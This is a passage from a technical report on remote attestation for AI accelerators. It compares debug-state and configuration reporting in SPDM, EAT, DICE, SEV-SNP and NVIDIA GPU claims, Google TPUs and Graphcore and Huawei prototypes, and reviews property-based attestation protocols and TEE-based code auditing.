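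SEV-SNP shows that a large vendor can build property reports into a product without much added complexity. The processor signs a report in which a few flag bits, at fixed positions, indicate which of the host's powers are switched off. The report also contains a code hash, and the customer needs both the flags and the hash. The flags cover only a virtual machine on the processor, not an accelerator attached to it.

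### Comparing the formats

The formats differ in how much the customer can read and in how long a recorded value stays true.

| Format | Readable or hashed? | Who writes it? | Can the setting change after boot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM debug and device mode | Readable | The device's firmware or hardware | Yes. Some devices also report whether debugging was active earlier |
| SPDM hardware and firmware configuration | The vendor chooses | The device's firmware or hardware | Depends on the setting |
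| EAT debug status | Readable | The device's attestation software, or a verifier passing on a result | Yes for values 0 to 2, only by the manufacturer for 3, no for 4 |
| DICE mode | Readable in the certificate, and also part of the key | The code or hardware that starts the next stage | Possibly, but the key and certificate stay the same until a restart |
| Caliptra's PCRs | Hashed | Caliptra's boot code | Depends on the chip, and the start-up record stays in the register |
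| PCR 7 on a PC | Hashed, with a readable log | The PC's start-up firmware | Possibly, and the register may not show it |
| SEV-SNP policy | Readable | The host proposes it, and the processor's firmware records and enforces it | No, it is fixed for the life of the virtual machine |

A readable value is easier to use, but readability doesn't make it more accurate. In every row, the customer depends on a vendor's firmware or hardware to record the setting correctly.

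Only the SEV-SNP policy and the two permanent EAT values rule out a later change by the operator, and value 3 does so only if the operator isn't also the manufacturer. The other formats describe a moment or a period that has already ended. TDISP, a separate PCIe mechanism, can lock parts of a device's configuration while a confidential virtual machine uses it.

### Where would cache partitioning go?

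None of these formats has a standard entry for a partitioned cache. The closest is the SEV-SNP flag for multithreading, since two programs on the same core share that core's caches. Forbidding multithreading removes one kind of sharing on the processor, but it doesn't divide the larger caches that several cores use, and it has no effect on a GPU.

Vendors can still report the setting in several places. In SPDM, they could include it in the hardware configuration, the firmware configuration, or a manifest. The header of a structured manifest identifies the vendor or standards body that defined the format, and DMTF leaves the contents to them. In EAT, a vendor could define its own claim. The Open Profile for DICE sets aside 32 of its 64 configuration bytes for any security settings the implementer chooses, and vendors could also use the vendor field in the Trusted Computing Group's certificate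 format.

The standards bodies deliberately left room for device-specific details. According to the Trusted Computing Group draft, some statements about security apply to nearly all devices of a type, while others are unique to one. In RFC 9711, the claim for measurement results reports only whether a check succeeded, failed or didn't run. The IETF similarly considers it impossible to standardize what to measure across all hardware and software, so the recipient has to ask the supplier of the measurement system what a success means.

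A common field would probably work better for debug ports than for caches. Almost every complex chip has some debug facility, and "off since boot" means roughly the same on all of them. Cache designs vary far more. A single yes or no for "partitioned" could not distinguish a chip with no shared cache from one with an unprotected shared cache, and would not show whether a partition separates tenants or only jobs of the same tenant.

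Without a common field, the company in the running example has to write a separate cache rule for each vendor. It needs to know where each vendor puts the entry, how to decode it, and whether the firmware read the setting at start-up or when it made the report. If a vendor supplies only a hash of the whole configuration, the company can't check the cache setting separately and must rely on the vendor's list of approved configurations. By contrast, one debug rule can cover every accelerator that supports the standard SPDM entry or the EAT claim.

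## What do the accelerators now in data centers report?

The standard formats have fields for debug state, but each vendor decides which fields its devices fill in and how much of the result the customer sees. For each GPU, NVIDIA gives the customer a readable debug status and secure-boot status, and reduces most of the remaining evidence about the device's state to a single pass or fail. Google's own systems do the checking for Private AI Compute, which runs requests from phones on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Research prototypes on Graphcore and Huawei chips need no trusted host processor, but they mostly enforce safe settings instead of reporting them.

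### NVIDIA's claims about a GPU

A customer can usually have a verifier check an NVIDIA GPU's signed report instead of reading it. The verifier then issues a token, which is a signed list of claims about the result. The verifier can be NVIDIA's software running in the customer's virtual machine, or the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the token contains.

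Version 3.0 of the list has 31 claims about each GPU. Most of them describe the checking, such as whether the verifier could fetch the reference values, whether the certificates were valid, and whether the report contained the right challenge. Others identify the GPU and give the versions of its driver and its VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. Only three concern the state of the device:

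| Claim | Possible values | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| measres | success, fail | Whether the report's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values |
| secboot | true, false | Whether secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | enabled, disabled | Whether the GPU's debug facilities are on |

The reference values come in two signed files, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. The verifier checks that no measurement record has a value defined in both files. "measres" is code-hash attestation in which the customer sees only whether the report's records match the files, not the hashes themselves.

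The other two claims are security properties of the kind that critics of code hashes wanted in 2004. A customer can require that debugging be "disabled" without knowing which firmware the GPU runs. The EAT standard defines five values for the debug claim, but NVIDIA uses only two, so its "disabled" could have any of four EAT meanings. A cautious customer has to assume the weakest meaning, which is only that debugging is currently off.

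NVIDIA does not explain in the list how the verifier determines the debug status. In the H100 reports that Gu and colleagues examined, each of the 64 records contained a hash. The verifier may therefore infer that debugging is off when the records match those of a GPU with debugging off. If so, "dbgstat" gives the result of the hash comparison in a more convenient form but provides the customer with no additional evidence.

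The version of the claims also affects what the customer learns. In version 1.0, the remote service's list included the debug and secure-boot claims, but the list for the verifier inside the virtual machine did not. The remote service could also return the number of each mismatched record, along with the actual and expected values. The lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit those details, so a customer who sees "fail" may have to look elsewhere for the cause.

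None of the lists includes a claim for cache partitioning, MIG partitions, or whether the GPU is in production or developer confidential mode.

### What do the measurements cover?

According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an H100's signed measurements cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. This is easy to miss because the token includes a driver version and the verifier checks a "driver" file of reference values. A tampered driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encryption keys it negotiates with the GPU, and the GPU's report would still match the reference values. The customer therefore has to check the driver through the host processor's attestation of the virtual machine.

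Outsiders know much less about what the individual records mean. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the start-up process from driver code, patents, a conference talk and a post by an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum. The forum post gave the order in which the GPU's security processors start.

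In the talk, the speakers said that one processor inside the GPU sets up the protected mode and performs attestation, while NVIDIA's patents assign both jobs to another. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it matters to a customer who wants to know which firmware reads a setting and when. The driver code also suggests that NVIDIA moved some start-up work from one processor to the other with Blackwell, so an analysis of the H100 may not hold for its successor.

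The researchers found that the GPU can store its protected-mode setting in a memory chip on the card, but that a new setting takes effect only after a reset. They also conclude from NVIDIA's patents that during such a reset the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. If the hardware works this way, an operator cannot switch the protection off during a job and then read the weights.

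### Checks that the customer's own software has to make

CENSUS tested attestation on early-access machines in Google's cloud that combined an H100 with an Intel processor. The processor protected the virtual machine with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. At the time, Intel's service for checking both chips together did not work on these machines because of compatibility problems, so the testers linked the two attestations themselves:

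1. A client outside the cloud sends a challenge to a server program in the virtual machine. The server creates a certificate and requests a TDX report that includes the challenge and the certificate's hash.
2. The client checks the report's signature, its measurements, the challenge and the certificate.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection with that certificate and asks the server to attest the GPU.
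4. The server generates its own challenge. It checks that the GPU's confidential mode is on, that the GPU is not in developer mode and that it is "ready" for work, and then attests the GPU.
5. The client checks the resulting token against a policy and uploads the workload.

The certificate prevents the operator from answering the two requests from different machines. The client still relies on the server for much of what it learns about the GPU. This includes whether the GPU's report is fresh, because the server chose the challenge.

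Developer mode, which is for debugging and profiling, relaxes protections that production workloads need. The "ready" state blocks work until the virtual machine has finished setting up the GPU. CENSUS found that this state had no technical definition and did not appear in the attestation report. A remote customer therefore depends on software in the virtual machine to check both conditions and stop if either is wrong.

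These checks can be good evidence if the TDX measurements cover the software that makes them. The customer identifies a small program by its hash, and the program reports properties that the customer could not learn from the hash of the GPU's firmware. IBM researchers proposed a similar intermediary for PCs in 2004. But on the H100 each customer has to build the intermediary, and a customer who relies only on NVIDIA's token would not see the result.

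The testers also tried to divide the H100 with MIG, but the command failed with "Not Supported". They could not tell whether the cause was the cloud's machine type, the hardware configuration, or a limit of the driver or firmware in confidential virtual machines. The missing MIG claim matters little if confidential customers always receive a whole GPU, but a customer who rents part of one would need to know how the operator had divided it, and couldn't learn this from the published claims.

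### Several GPUs at once

Large models often need more than one GPU. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU because the protected mode did not support several on their H100 server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that on Blackwell systems, the protected mode also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The customer checks a TDX report and the GPU's report together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after that check succeeds.

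The chips that route NVLink traffic need attestation too. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a separate token for these switches, with secure-boot and debug claims. An optional claim identifies each switch's GPU connections, and a GPU's token can identify its switch connections. A customer could compare the two lists to check whether a GPU is connected to an unattested switch.

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, extends this to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The platform's seven new chips are in full production. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential computing with device attestation is available on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. However, even version 3.0 of the published list of GPU claims names only Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere, in the architecture claim, so the list does not show whether Rubin reports any additional settings.

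### The proposed format for Azure

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common token for confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their draft is *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). With the token, customers would not have to interpret a different format from each verifier. The token would also show whether the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs belong together.

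The draft separates claims that the verifier copied from a device's evidence from claims that state the verifier's own conclusions. The difference between the host and the GPU is striking. For the processor and the virtual machine, the copied claims include five about debugging:

- whether the host can debug the protected virtual machine
- whether boot debugging was on
- whether kernel debugging was on
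- whether hypervisor debugging was on
- whether the guest system's debuggers were disabled at start-up

The only claims copied for the GPU are its maker and model. The draft has no GPU debug claim like NVIDIA's "dbgstat". Everything else about the GPU's state comes from NVIDIA's verifier as a conclusion, such as a grade for the GPU's configuration.

The GPU part does give more detail about the comparison with reference values. It sorts the measured components into those that match, those that don't match, and those for which the verifier found no reference value. It lists the components by name, which makes the result easier to interpret than the record numbers in NVIDIA's first version. For example, a reader can tell a mismatch in hardware configuration from a mismatch in firmware, which is a different problem.

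The sample token in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal and colleagues, 2026), the draft's July revision, shows why a customer should read these lists. The GPU's overall status is "affirming", the favorable result, but its fuses and some of its firmware are among the components without a reference value. The Intel processor is also "affirming", although the token marks its firmware as out of date and lists two security advisories. The sample is an illustration rather than a real machine's output, since the GPU's encoded model name is GH100, a Hopper chip, while the measured components belong to GB100, a Blackwell chip. Still, a key service that checked only the overall status would release a model key to such a machine.

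The token also has a field for the purpose of the GPU's attestation. The field distinguishes between two ways of connecting a protected GPU to the virtual machine, and attestation that an operator uses to manage its own equipment. A customer can therefore reject a genuine token produced for another purpose.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of GPUs stays fixed after set-up, because the token describes the machine only at the time of the check. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over NVLink. A customer who splits a model across GPUs that share such data over NVLink would be outside the draft's trust model, even if the hardware encrypts the link.

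Customers rely on NVIDIA's verifier even when they use another company's service. For a combined check of the processor and GPU, Intel verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. A customer who runs the verifier in its own virtual machine still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

### Google's TPUs

Private AI Compute serves phone users, who never rent a machine or choose its software. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), consultants at the security firm NCC Group describe 100 person-days of reviews that Google commissioned. The phone sends a request to a front-end server, which passes it to another server that chooses a TPU platform. After the TPU runs the model, a further server filters the response.

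These intermediate servers run in TEEs on ordinary processors and produce attestation reports, but the phone does not evaluate them. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key service holds the private key and uses it only for a front-end server that has an authorization token. Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks in Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. In RFC 9334's terms, Google runs the attester, the verifier and the relying party.

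The consultants' overview describes attestation for the TEEs on ordinary processors, but no report from the TPU chip itself. A signed TPU report would do little for a user who distrusts Google as a whole, because Google designs and builds the chip and would also control the signing key. Anderson and colleagues point out that a chip's maker can always add a hidden way to extract data. Such a user can't rely on cryptographic methods that keep the data encrypted during the computation either, because they are far too slow for AI models.

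The design protects mainly against individual employees. Anderson and colleagues concluded that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, as an organization, decided to allow it. The company with the model key wants a stronger guarantee from its cloud, but this one does protect against a rogue administrator, which is a more likely threat than the whole provider conspiring.

The consultants checked by hand some settings that a property report might have covered. Some controlled crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory that engineers study after a failure. Like an open debug port, a crash dump can expose whatever the program was processing. Google had turned off ordinary dumps in the three programs that, by its account, handle raw user data. It showed this by crashing each one while the consultants watched over a shared screen. In the program that serves the model, two settings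 still allowed a remote form of crash dump, which Google said collected only metadata.

Google gives administrators broad permissions while the service loads, for tasks such as repairs, and narrower ones once it is running. According to Google, nobody can use the broad permissions to reach data in the running service. The consultants found the rules appropriate but did not analyze how Google implements them.

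Such a review can uncover problems that no hash would show, but it describes the settings only at the time of the review. Google could change them the next day, and the user could not detect the change from the phone's connection. Google already publishes hashes of the server programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### Graphcore's design without a trusted host

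NVIDIA's protected mode depends on a TEE in the host's processor, so a customer must trust two vendors' chips and a large amount of software in the virtual machine. A few research designs don't require trust in the host. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) added a protected mode of this kind to Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*.

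A separate security chip on the IPU's board acts as the root of trust. It derives the device's identity from its own secret, and its firmware starts and ends protected jobs and signs the attestation reports. The certificates identify all updatable firmware, and the reports describe the IPU and the particular job. After checking both, customers release the keys to their code and data, and the IPU decrypts the code and data only inside its own chip.

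The IPU's architecture makes some property reports unnecessary. Its 1,472 small processing units share about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, and every access takes a fixed time. The chip therefore needs no cache for this memory, which leaves no cache for a tenant to learn from. Each protected job also has the entire IPU to itself. A customer who knows that a chip is a genuine GC200 with these extensions doesn't need a further claim about cache partitioning or neighboring tenants.

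Configuration is also partly enforced, since the host can no longer change the IPU's settings once a protected job is in place. In the prototype, a microcontroller on the board starts the IPUs through JTAG, an interface engineers commonly use for debugging. This is a weak point because Vaswani and colleagues had to trust the microcontroller's firmware and the wiring between the chips. They suggest moving the root of trust onto the IPU itself, which would remove this dependence.

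In tests that trained standard neural networks, the protection reduced performance by less than 5%. The additions took up less than 1% of the chip. Graphcore manufactured the IPU with this experimental support, but the evaluation used a development board from 2020. The researchers wrote that turning the prototype into a product would take significant work.

### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

Huawei's researchers built a similar design by changing only the firmware and software of the Ascend 910A, an existing data-center accelerator. They first described it in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). The lead author also worked on the earlier property-based scheme with PCR 23, but this design handles settings differently.

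*GUARDAIN*, the successor paper by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, lists firmware integrity and the restriction of debugging as separate requirements. At start-up, a control processor on the accelerator checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The paper calls this measured boot, although a signature check alone would be secure boot. The design also derives the keys for each session from a measurement of the firmware and a key in the chip's fuses. While setting up these keys, the accelerator sends its signed firmware version to the customer.

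The firmware then refuses all debugging commands from the host, including those that inspect memory or profile a program. A customer who trusts this firmware version can conclude that these commands are blocked without needing a separate debug field. Code-hash attestation works well here because the firmware fixes the setting. The same reasoning does not extend to a physical debug port, because someone using one might bypass the firmware.

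To isolate memory, the accelerator removes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the model and data, and restores access only after encrypting the results or erasing the sensitive contents. The host has no setting that reverses this order.

GuardAIn also checks the tasks the host sends to the accelerator. Multiplying two matrices, for example, takes three tasks: copying the matrices in, multiplying them and copying the result out. A hostile host could insert another task that copies the model's weights into the result. To prevent this, the model's owner computes a cryptographic tag over the sequence of programs, and the person supplying the data computes one over the memory addresses where those programs should start. The accelerator recomputes both tags and stops if either differs. Matching tags show that the right programs will run in the right order, which neither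 a firmware hash nor a closed debug port could establish.

In tests with inputs of about 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), the protections slowed inference by only 0.91% on a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% on one with 8 billion. The larger model spends more time computing, so encrypting inputs and results takes a smaller share of the total time. Training slowed by 0.16% for a language model with 162 million parameters and by less than 0.001% for an image model. These figures exclude the one-time set-up.

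Dhar, Thorens and colleagues chose not to share the chip between tenants. They argue that large language models leave little memory for other tenants. A model with 13 billion parameters takes about 28 of the Ascend's 32 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, before counting the memory needed for long inputs. Giving each tenant a whole chip removes the need to report partitions, but makes the design a poor fit for operators who rent out small shares of a chip. The host can still see the model's structure, though not its weights.

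### Comparing what the customer learns

The table covers what the customer can learn about the accelerator itself, not about the host's processor.

| System | Firmware identity | Debug state | Partitioning | Who verifies? | Can the customer interpret it without the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs, claims version 3.0 | Hashes, reduced to pass or fail, plus version numbers | Enabled or disabled | No claim | NVIDIA's service, or NVIDIA's software in the customer's virtual machine | The debug and secure-boot claims, but not the hashes |
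| NVIDIA GPUs, Azure draft | Lists of components that match or don't | No separate claim | No claim | NVIDIA's verifier, with the result copied into a common token | The component names, but not their measurements |
| Google TPU in Private AI Compute | No chip report in NCC Group's overview | None in the overview | None in the overview | Borg Prime checks the surrounding servers | No |
| Graphcore GC200 prototype | Certificates for updatable firmware | No separate entry in the design overview | One job per chip by design | The customers who hold the keys | Only in part, since they need to know the design and the good firmware versions |
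| Huawei Ascend 910A prototype | Signed firmware version | Follows from the firmware, which blocks debug commands | One tenant per chip by design | The owners of the model and the data | Only in part, since they need to know what the firmware does |

Among these systems, only NVIDIA's current claims give the customer an explicit debug state for the accelerator, and the verifier may derive even this from hashes. The prototypes instead fix the important settings, so the customer needs to know only the device and its firmware. This is simpler for the customer, but it works only if the operator can do without the options that the designers removed.

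The company in the running example could use both kinds of evidence on a rented H100. Its key service could require NVIDIA's token to show that the measurement comparison succeeded, secure boot was enabled and debugging was disabled. It would add checks for developer mode and the "ready" state to the measured software in its virtual machine. It could not use the published claims to write a rule about the GPU's cache or MIG partitions, so it would have to insist on a whole GPU and find another way to confirm that it had received one.

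## Who vouches that a measured state has the claimed property?

The value C, or a readable entry such as "debug: disabled", is good evidence of a closed debug port only if the device's firmware records it correctly, so someone has to establish that the firmware does.

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) lists three ways to establish a property. A trusted component can force the machine to behave as required, for example by enforcing an access policy. A checker can analyze the code, as in semantic attestation (2004). A third party that both sides trust can examine a configuration and certify that it has the property. The paper's protocol uses certification, as most of the early protocols did.

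### Property certificates

In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed property certificates, which are statements signed by the third party that configuration S provides property P. On a PC, S is the set of hashes that the machine records as it starts. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that interested groups first agree on standard profiles, so that the third party doesn't receive too many different requests. For example, users might write a profile for protecting privacy, and film sellers might write one for protecting films.

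The third party issues its certificates in advance. In the simplest version, an extended TPM does the checking when a customer asks about a machine. The TPM receives the property P that the customer requires, the third party's public key, a fresh challenge, and a certificate for some property P' and configuration S'. It then takes four steps:

1. It checks the third party's signature on the certificate.
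2. It checks that P' = P, because a certificate for another property would be irrelevant.
3. It checks that S' = S, where S is the configuration in its own registers. Otherwise an operator could run unsafe firmware and present the certificate of a safe version.
4. It signs P together with the challenge.

The customer verifies the TPM's signature and the challenge, and learns that the machine has property P but not which configuration provides it. A real implementation would also need to include the third party's key in what the TPM signs. Otherwise, an operator could substitute the key of a certifier it controls, because all messages to the TPM pass through the host.

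Certificates can also become wrong. If somebody finds a flaw in configuration S, the third party has to withdraw the certificate for it, but the customer never sees which certificate the TPM used. Sadeghi and Stüble conclude that the TPM would need extra functions to expose a revoked certificate. Certificates that expire quickly would be simpler, but Sadeghi and Stüble consider this solution unsatisfying.

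### Choosing whom to believe

Poritz and colleagues moved the checking from the TPM to an intermediary, which they call a verification proxy. The customer sends the proxy a challenge and a trust policy listing the certifiers the customer accepts. The proxy obtains a TPM quote and the measurement log from the machine, works out the configuration, and looks up certificates from those certifiers. It then returns a signed list of the properties that the certificates support.

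The certifiers may be manufacturers, evaluation authorities, or owners who certify the code on their own machines. A customer can trust an organization for one kind of statement but not another. For example, it might believe a software distributor about which files belong to a product, but not about whether the product is secure. The company with the model key could accept an accelerator vendor's word that a hash belongs to a particular firmware release, but ask an outside evaluator whether that release reports the debug port correctly.

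The customer relies on the proxy to report properties accurately, and the machine's owner relies on it to keep the configuration private. The proxy can run on a separate machine or in an isolated part of the machine under examination. Even a correct answer may reveal more than the owner intends. For example, if the customer accepts certificates from only one software vendor, a favorable answer shows that the machine runs only that vendor's software.

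NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service does a similar job for GPUs, but the customer can't choose a different certifier.

### Hiding the configuration

Sadeghi and Stüble also sketched cryptographic methods that hide the configuration. One uses group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed a message but not which member. The group's public key represents a property P, and the third party creates a separate private key for each configuration that has P. It ties each key to its configuration so that a machine can't use the key in any other state.

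The customer learns only that an approved configuration made the signature. The third party can add keys for new configurations, and some schemes also let it exclude a flawed one. In a dispute, a designated party can identify which configuration signed.

Another method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The TPM signs S and the challenge in the usual way, but the host hides S, the signature and the property certificate from the customer. It proves to the customer that the signature and certificate are valid and refer to the same configuration, that the certificate is for P, and that the challenge is the right one. The customer doesn't have to trust the software that constructs the proof, because a false proof would fail. Only the machine's owner has to trust that software, since it could leak S.

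Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a full protocol in 2006. The certificate issuer represents a configuration by the number *cs* and a property by the number *ps*. A certificate for the pair consists of three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

Z = A^e × R0^cs × R1^ps × T^v (mod n)

The numbers Z, R0, R1, T and n make up the issuer's public key. Nobody knows a practical way to find A, e and v for a new pair without the matching private key.

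When a customer sends a challenge, the TPM chooses a random number r and computes a commitment K:

K = g^cs × h^r (mod p)

Here g, h and p are public. The commitment hides *cs* and prevents anyone from later passing off a different configuration as the committed one. The TPM signs K together with the challenge and gives r to the host. The host disguises A with a random factor and proves in zero knowledge that the configuration inside K also appears in a valid certificate for *ps*. The customer can check the proof without learning *cs* and can't tell from two proofs whether they concern the same configuration.

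The issuer stays offline even when a configuration becomes unsafe. The customer presents a list of configurations it rejects, and the host proves that its own is not among them. The list may come from the issuer, but the customer and the machine's owner can also negotiate their own. A customer could therefore refuse a firmware version the issuer still approves.

Chen and colleagues proved that the protocol is secure under standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain number theory problems. The proof covers forged and linked messages, but not the issuer's judgment. If the issuer certified an unsafe configuration by mistake, every step of the protocol would still succeed. Chen and colleagues add that such issuers are commonly liable only for intentional misbehavior, not for weaknesses they fail to detect.

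### An agreed list instead of a certifier

Two years later, *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) removed the need for an issuer. The customer and the machine's owner first agree on a list of configurations that they both consider to have the property. The machine then proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which one it is.

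The proof uses a ring signature, which resembles a group signature but needs no manager to hand out keys. The TPM again computes and signs the commitment K = g^cs × h^r and gives r to the host. The host and the customer each divide K by g^cs_j for every configuration cs_j on the list, and treat the results as public keys. For the machine's true configuration, the factor g^cs cancels and leaves h^r, so the host has the private key, r, for that entry only. The host signs the customer's challenge with r. The signature shows only that the signer had one of the private keys.

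A toy example with p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9 shows how this works. Suppose the agreed configurations are 2, 3 and 7, the machine has configuration 3, and r = 5. All calculations are modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

- 4^3 = 18 and 9^5 = 8, so K = 18 × 8 = 6
- the public key for configuration 2 is 6 ÷ 4^2 = 9
- the public key for configuration 3 is 6 ÷ 4^3 = 8
- the public key for configuration 7 is 6 ÷ 4^7 = 18

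The host has the private key for 8, because 9^5 = 8. The customer can't tell from K which configuration the machine has, since 4^2 × 9^1 and 4^7 × 9^10 also equal 6. With numbers this small, anyone could find all three private keys by trial and error. Chen and colleagues suggested a p of 1,024 bits, which made such a search impractical.

The TPM does the same amount of work however long the list is, but the ring signature grows with the list. A list of 100 configurations requires 101 numbers of 20 bytes each, or about two kilobytes. TPMs at the time had no command for creating and signing such a commitment, though Chen and colleagues thought a firmware change could add one.

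A short list does little to hide the configuration. If it has only two entries, the customer has an even chance of guessing the right one. The customer could also narrow it down by repeating the protocol with different lists and checking which entries they share. The owner therefore has to refuse lists that are too short and watch for repeated requests.

The customer's own judgment now replaces the third party's. A customer can write the list itself if it knows which firmware versions are safe. Otherwise it still needs advice, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it can choose its own adviser, and the machine's owner doesn't have to trust that adviser.

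The company renting an accelerator needs little of this cryptography, because the signed report already identifies the firmware. The certifier could publish its property certificates, and the company could look up the reported hash and check for revocation itself. The protocols would still help an operator that wants to hide exact firmware versions from attackers who rent its machines. The harder problem for the company is finding somebody qualified to issue the certificates.

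### The vendor as judge of its own product

In the accelerator design by Dhar and colleagues, the vendor certifies properties through its list of approved final values for PCR 23. A similar 2007 design for PCs, by Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble, also recorded values that represented properties instead of file hashes. According to Chen and colleagues, that design still relied on a third party to certify the properties.

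One good reason to let the vendor decide is that it has the source code and the chip's design, and may be the only one that knows what every setting does. Another is that the customer has to trust the vendor's hardware anyway, since a dishonest vendor could build a chip that signs false reports even if someone independent had reviewed the firmware.

An honest vendor can still be wrong. It might overlook a way to open the port after start-up, or define "disabled" so narrowly that a port counts as disabled even if the manufacturer's own diagnostics can still use it. It also has a commercial reason to hesitate before removing a value from its list, because removal amounts to declaring its own product unsafe. A second certifier would help most with mistakes like these.

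Customers of confidential GPUs have few alternatives to relying on the vendor. CENSUS concluded that the way these systems sign their reports concentrates trust in the vendors. An evaluation laboratory could examine the firmware under a confidentiality agreement. Poritz and colleagues cite as a precedent an edition of SuSE Linux that had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security. But a certificate covers one configuration, so each firmware update would need a new certificate.

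### Auditing code that stays secret

A third party's certificate proves that the party signed it, but not that anyone inspected the code. Imamura's paper for an October 2026 workshop proposed a way to prove the inspection too. The design replaces the certifier with two programs that run in TEEs. One builds the finished program from source code, and the other audits the same source code. The code of these two programs must be open to inspection, but the source code they process stays secret.

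The builder follows an earlier proposal, *Attestable Builds*, by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025). Imamura added the auditor and the method for linking the two. Applied to an accelerator whose vendor wants to keep its firmware secret, the full procedure would work like this:

1. The vendor gives its source code and build settings to the builder, which hashes both, compiles the firmware and measures the result. The TEE signs a report that contains the two hashes and the firmware's measurement. The vendor gives the same source code and settings to the auditor, whose signed report contains the same two hashes, the audit's configuration and its verdicts.
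2. The vendor installs the finished firmware on the accelerator.
3. The vendor sends both reports to the customer's verifier.
4. The verifier attests the accelerator in the usual way and obtains the measurement of the firmware that it runs.
5. The verifier computes the builder's expected measurement from its public code and checks the builder's report.
6. It does the same for the auditor.
7. It checks that both reports contain the same hashes for the source code and build settings, and that the firmware measurement in the builder's report matches the one from the accelerator.

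If every check succeeds, the accelerator is running firmware that the builder compiled from the audited source code. Step 7 would fail if the vendor had shown the auditor a cleaner version of the source, because the two source hashes would differ, and step 6 would fail if the vendor had tampered with the auditor. The verifier sees the hashes, the audit's configuration and the verdicts, but neither the source code nor the firmware.

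The value of a verdict depends on the audit. A formal proof can establish that a program meets a specification under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, can show only that no failure appeared during the test. The most useful audit for the debug port would prove that the firmware records the label *c* only after reading the port's state as closed. That would give the customer good grounds for interpreting C, but an audit of source code can't show whether the hardware reports the port's state correctly.

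Imamura built the auditor but not the whole chain. The prototype runs in an Intel SGX enclave on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then puts a hash of the results and a hash of the script in the enclave's signed report. Imamura used Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run in an enclave, and did not have to change the audit tools' algorithms.

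Imamura argues that the overhead should be modest, because the tools run almost unmodified and the TEE slows them only by a constant factor, but gives no timings for the prototype. The argument is plausible, but a prototype that scans one script provides little evidence about the overhead of compiling and formally checking an accelerator's firmware.

The design also has several limits, most of which Imamura discusses:

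- **Favorable audits only.** A developer can run many audits and show only the ones that went well. A verdict therefore does not mean that no audit ever failed. Customers should decide in advance which audits they require, and with which settings.
- **Trusted tools.** A malicious compiler inside the builder could add a backdoor and still produce a valid report. This is why both programs must be open to inspection.
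- **Physical attacks.** Somebody with access to the hardware may be able to extract the keys that sign TEE reports. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the two programs and suggests a cloud provider. For accelerator firmware, this should not be a provider that designed the chip or that the customer is trying to guard against.
- **Revocation.** The reports contain no fresh challenge, because verifiers reuse them. If a flaw undermines the TEE that signed them, the developer has to repeat the build and the audit. The new build may have a different hash, and then the developer must also install it again.
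- **Dependencies.** A program may load a library when it runs, and that library can change without changing the program's own hash. The machine has to attest the library separately.

Imamura assumes that the software developer may be dishonest but the chip vendors are honest. That assumption is hard to apply to an NVIDIA GPU, because NVIDIA both writes the firmware and controls the keys that sign the GPU's measurements. Running the builder and auditor on another vendor's processor would prevent NVIDIA from faking the audit, but the customer would still rely on NVIDIA's hardware to report which firmware is running.

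Imamura suggests also auditing a model's weights and certifying its score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. Other systems specialize in such claims about models and datasets. Laminator can show which dataset a developer used to train a model, though Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes it as suited to small classifiers. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models on an Intel processor with an H100, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Its evidence includes the GPU's own attestation token, but it assumes that the GPU's hardware is trustworthy, so a customer learns nothing new about the GPU's debug port or cache.

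### Publishing the software

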